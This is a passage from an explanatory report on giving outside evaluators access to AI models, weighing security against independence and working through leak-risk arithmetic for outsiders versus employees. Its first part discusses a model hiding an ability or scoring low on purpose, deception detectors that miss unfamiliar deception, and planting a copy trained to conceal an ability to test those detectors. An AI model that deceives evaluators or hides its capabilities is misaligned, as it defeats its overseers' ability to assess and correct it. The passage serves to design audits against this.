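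This check needs the right to change the model's internals, the most dangerous type of access in RUSI's matrix. The company can remove much of the danger by giving her a separate copy that no customer will use and deleting it afterwards. She could start with activations from one layer and ask for more if the results are unclear. The activations should stay on the company's machines, and only scores and charts should leave the building. Because she may learn a lot about the model's design, she should work in a separated team. Charnock and colleagues expect this kind of white-box work to take more than 20 working days.

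Independence is a greater problem here than in the biology test. The low score is convenient for the company, and the logs would show that the evaluator doubts it. An outside custodian should therefore hold the logs. The evaluator could also give the custodian her list of planned tests at the start, so that readers would know if the company later persuaded her to drop one.

Her detectors might miss a form of deception they weren't trained on, as Goyal and colleagues' detectors often did. The company could help by training one of several copies of the model to hide an ability, without telling her which one. If she couldn't identify that copy with her detectors, she would have little reason to trust them when they found nothing in the real model.

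### Comparing six outsiders with thousands of employees

UA.News reported that METR has six researchers at Anthropic. Large developers give thousands of employees some access to confidential information. We can compare the risks by assuming that each of n people independently has the same probability p of leaking a secret in a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is then 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

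Nobody knows the true value of p, the chance that any one person leaks in a given year. If it is 0.1%, the chance of a leak from six outsiders is 1 − 0.999<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.6% a year. For 3,000 employees, the chance is about 95%.

The comparison is less favourable to outsiders if only 200 employees know the secret, or if each outsider is ten times as likely to leak as an employee, perhaps because she also works with competitors. The table shows the chance of at least one leak in a year.

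| | Employees only | With six equally reliable outsiders | With six outsiders at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 employees know the secret | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.3% |
| 200 employees know the secret | 18.1% | 18.6% | 22.9% |

In the top row, outsiders barely raise the probability of a leak, partly because one is already nearly certain. The expected number of leaks is a better measure there. The 3,000 employees would cause about three a year, and six equally reliable outsiders would add 0.006, an increase of 0.2%. For a secret that only 200 people know, six less reliable outsiders would raise the probability of a leak by almost five percentage points. A company therefore has a much better reason to restrict outsiders' access to a new model design than to documents that most of its staff can read.

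The formula also treats all leaks as equal, although a careless remark about a test result does much less damage than a stolen copy of the weights.

Its least realistic assumption is that the six outsiders' risks of leaking are independent. They may share an office network, a file store and a manager, so one break-in at their organisation could expose everything they know. Suppose the 0.1% covers only personal lapses, and there is also a 1% chance each year that someone hacks the evaluator's systems. The combined risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6%, more than twice the original figure. If the evaluator stores several developers' secrets on the same systems, one break-in could expose every developer's secrets.

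Employees share risks too, since one flaw in a company's login system could expose thousands of accounts. If p already includes such shared causes, the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak but understates the chance of many leaks at once. Staff who see colleagues ignore a rule are also more likely to ignore it themselves.

In the example with the hacked evaluator, more of the risk comes from shared systems than from the six people. Keeping the developer's secrets off the evaluator's systems would reduce the risk from shared systems, but more thorough background checks wouldn't.
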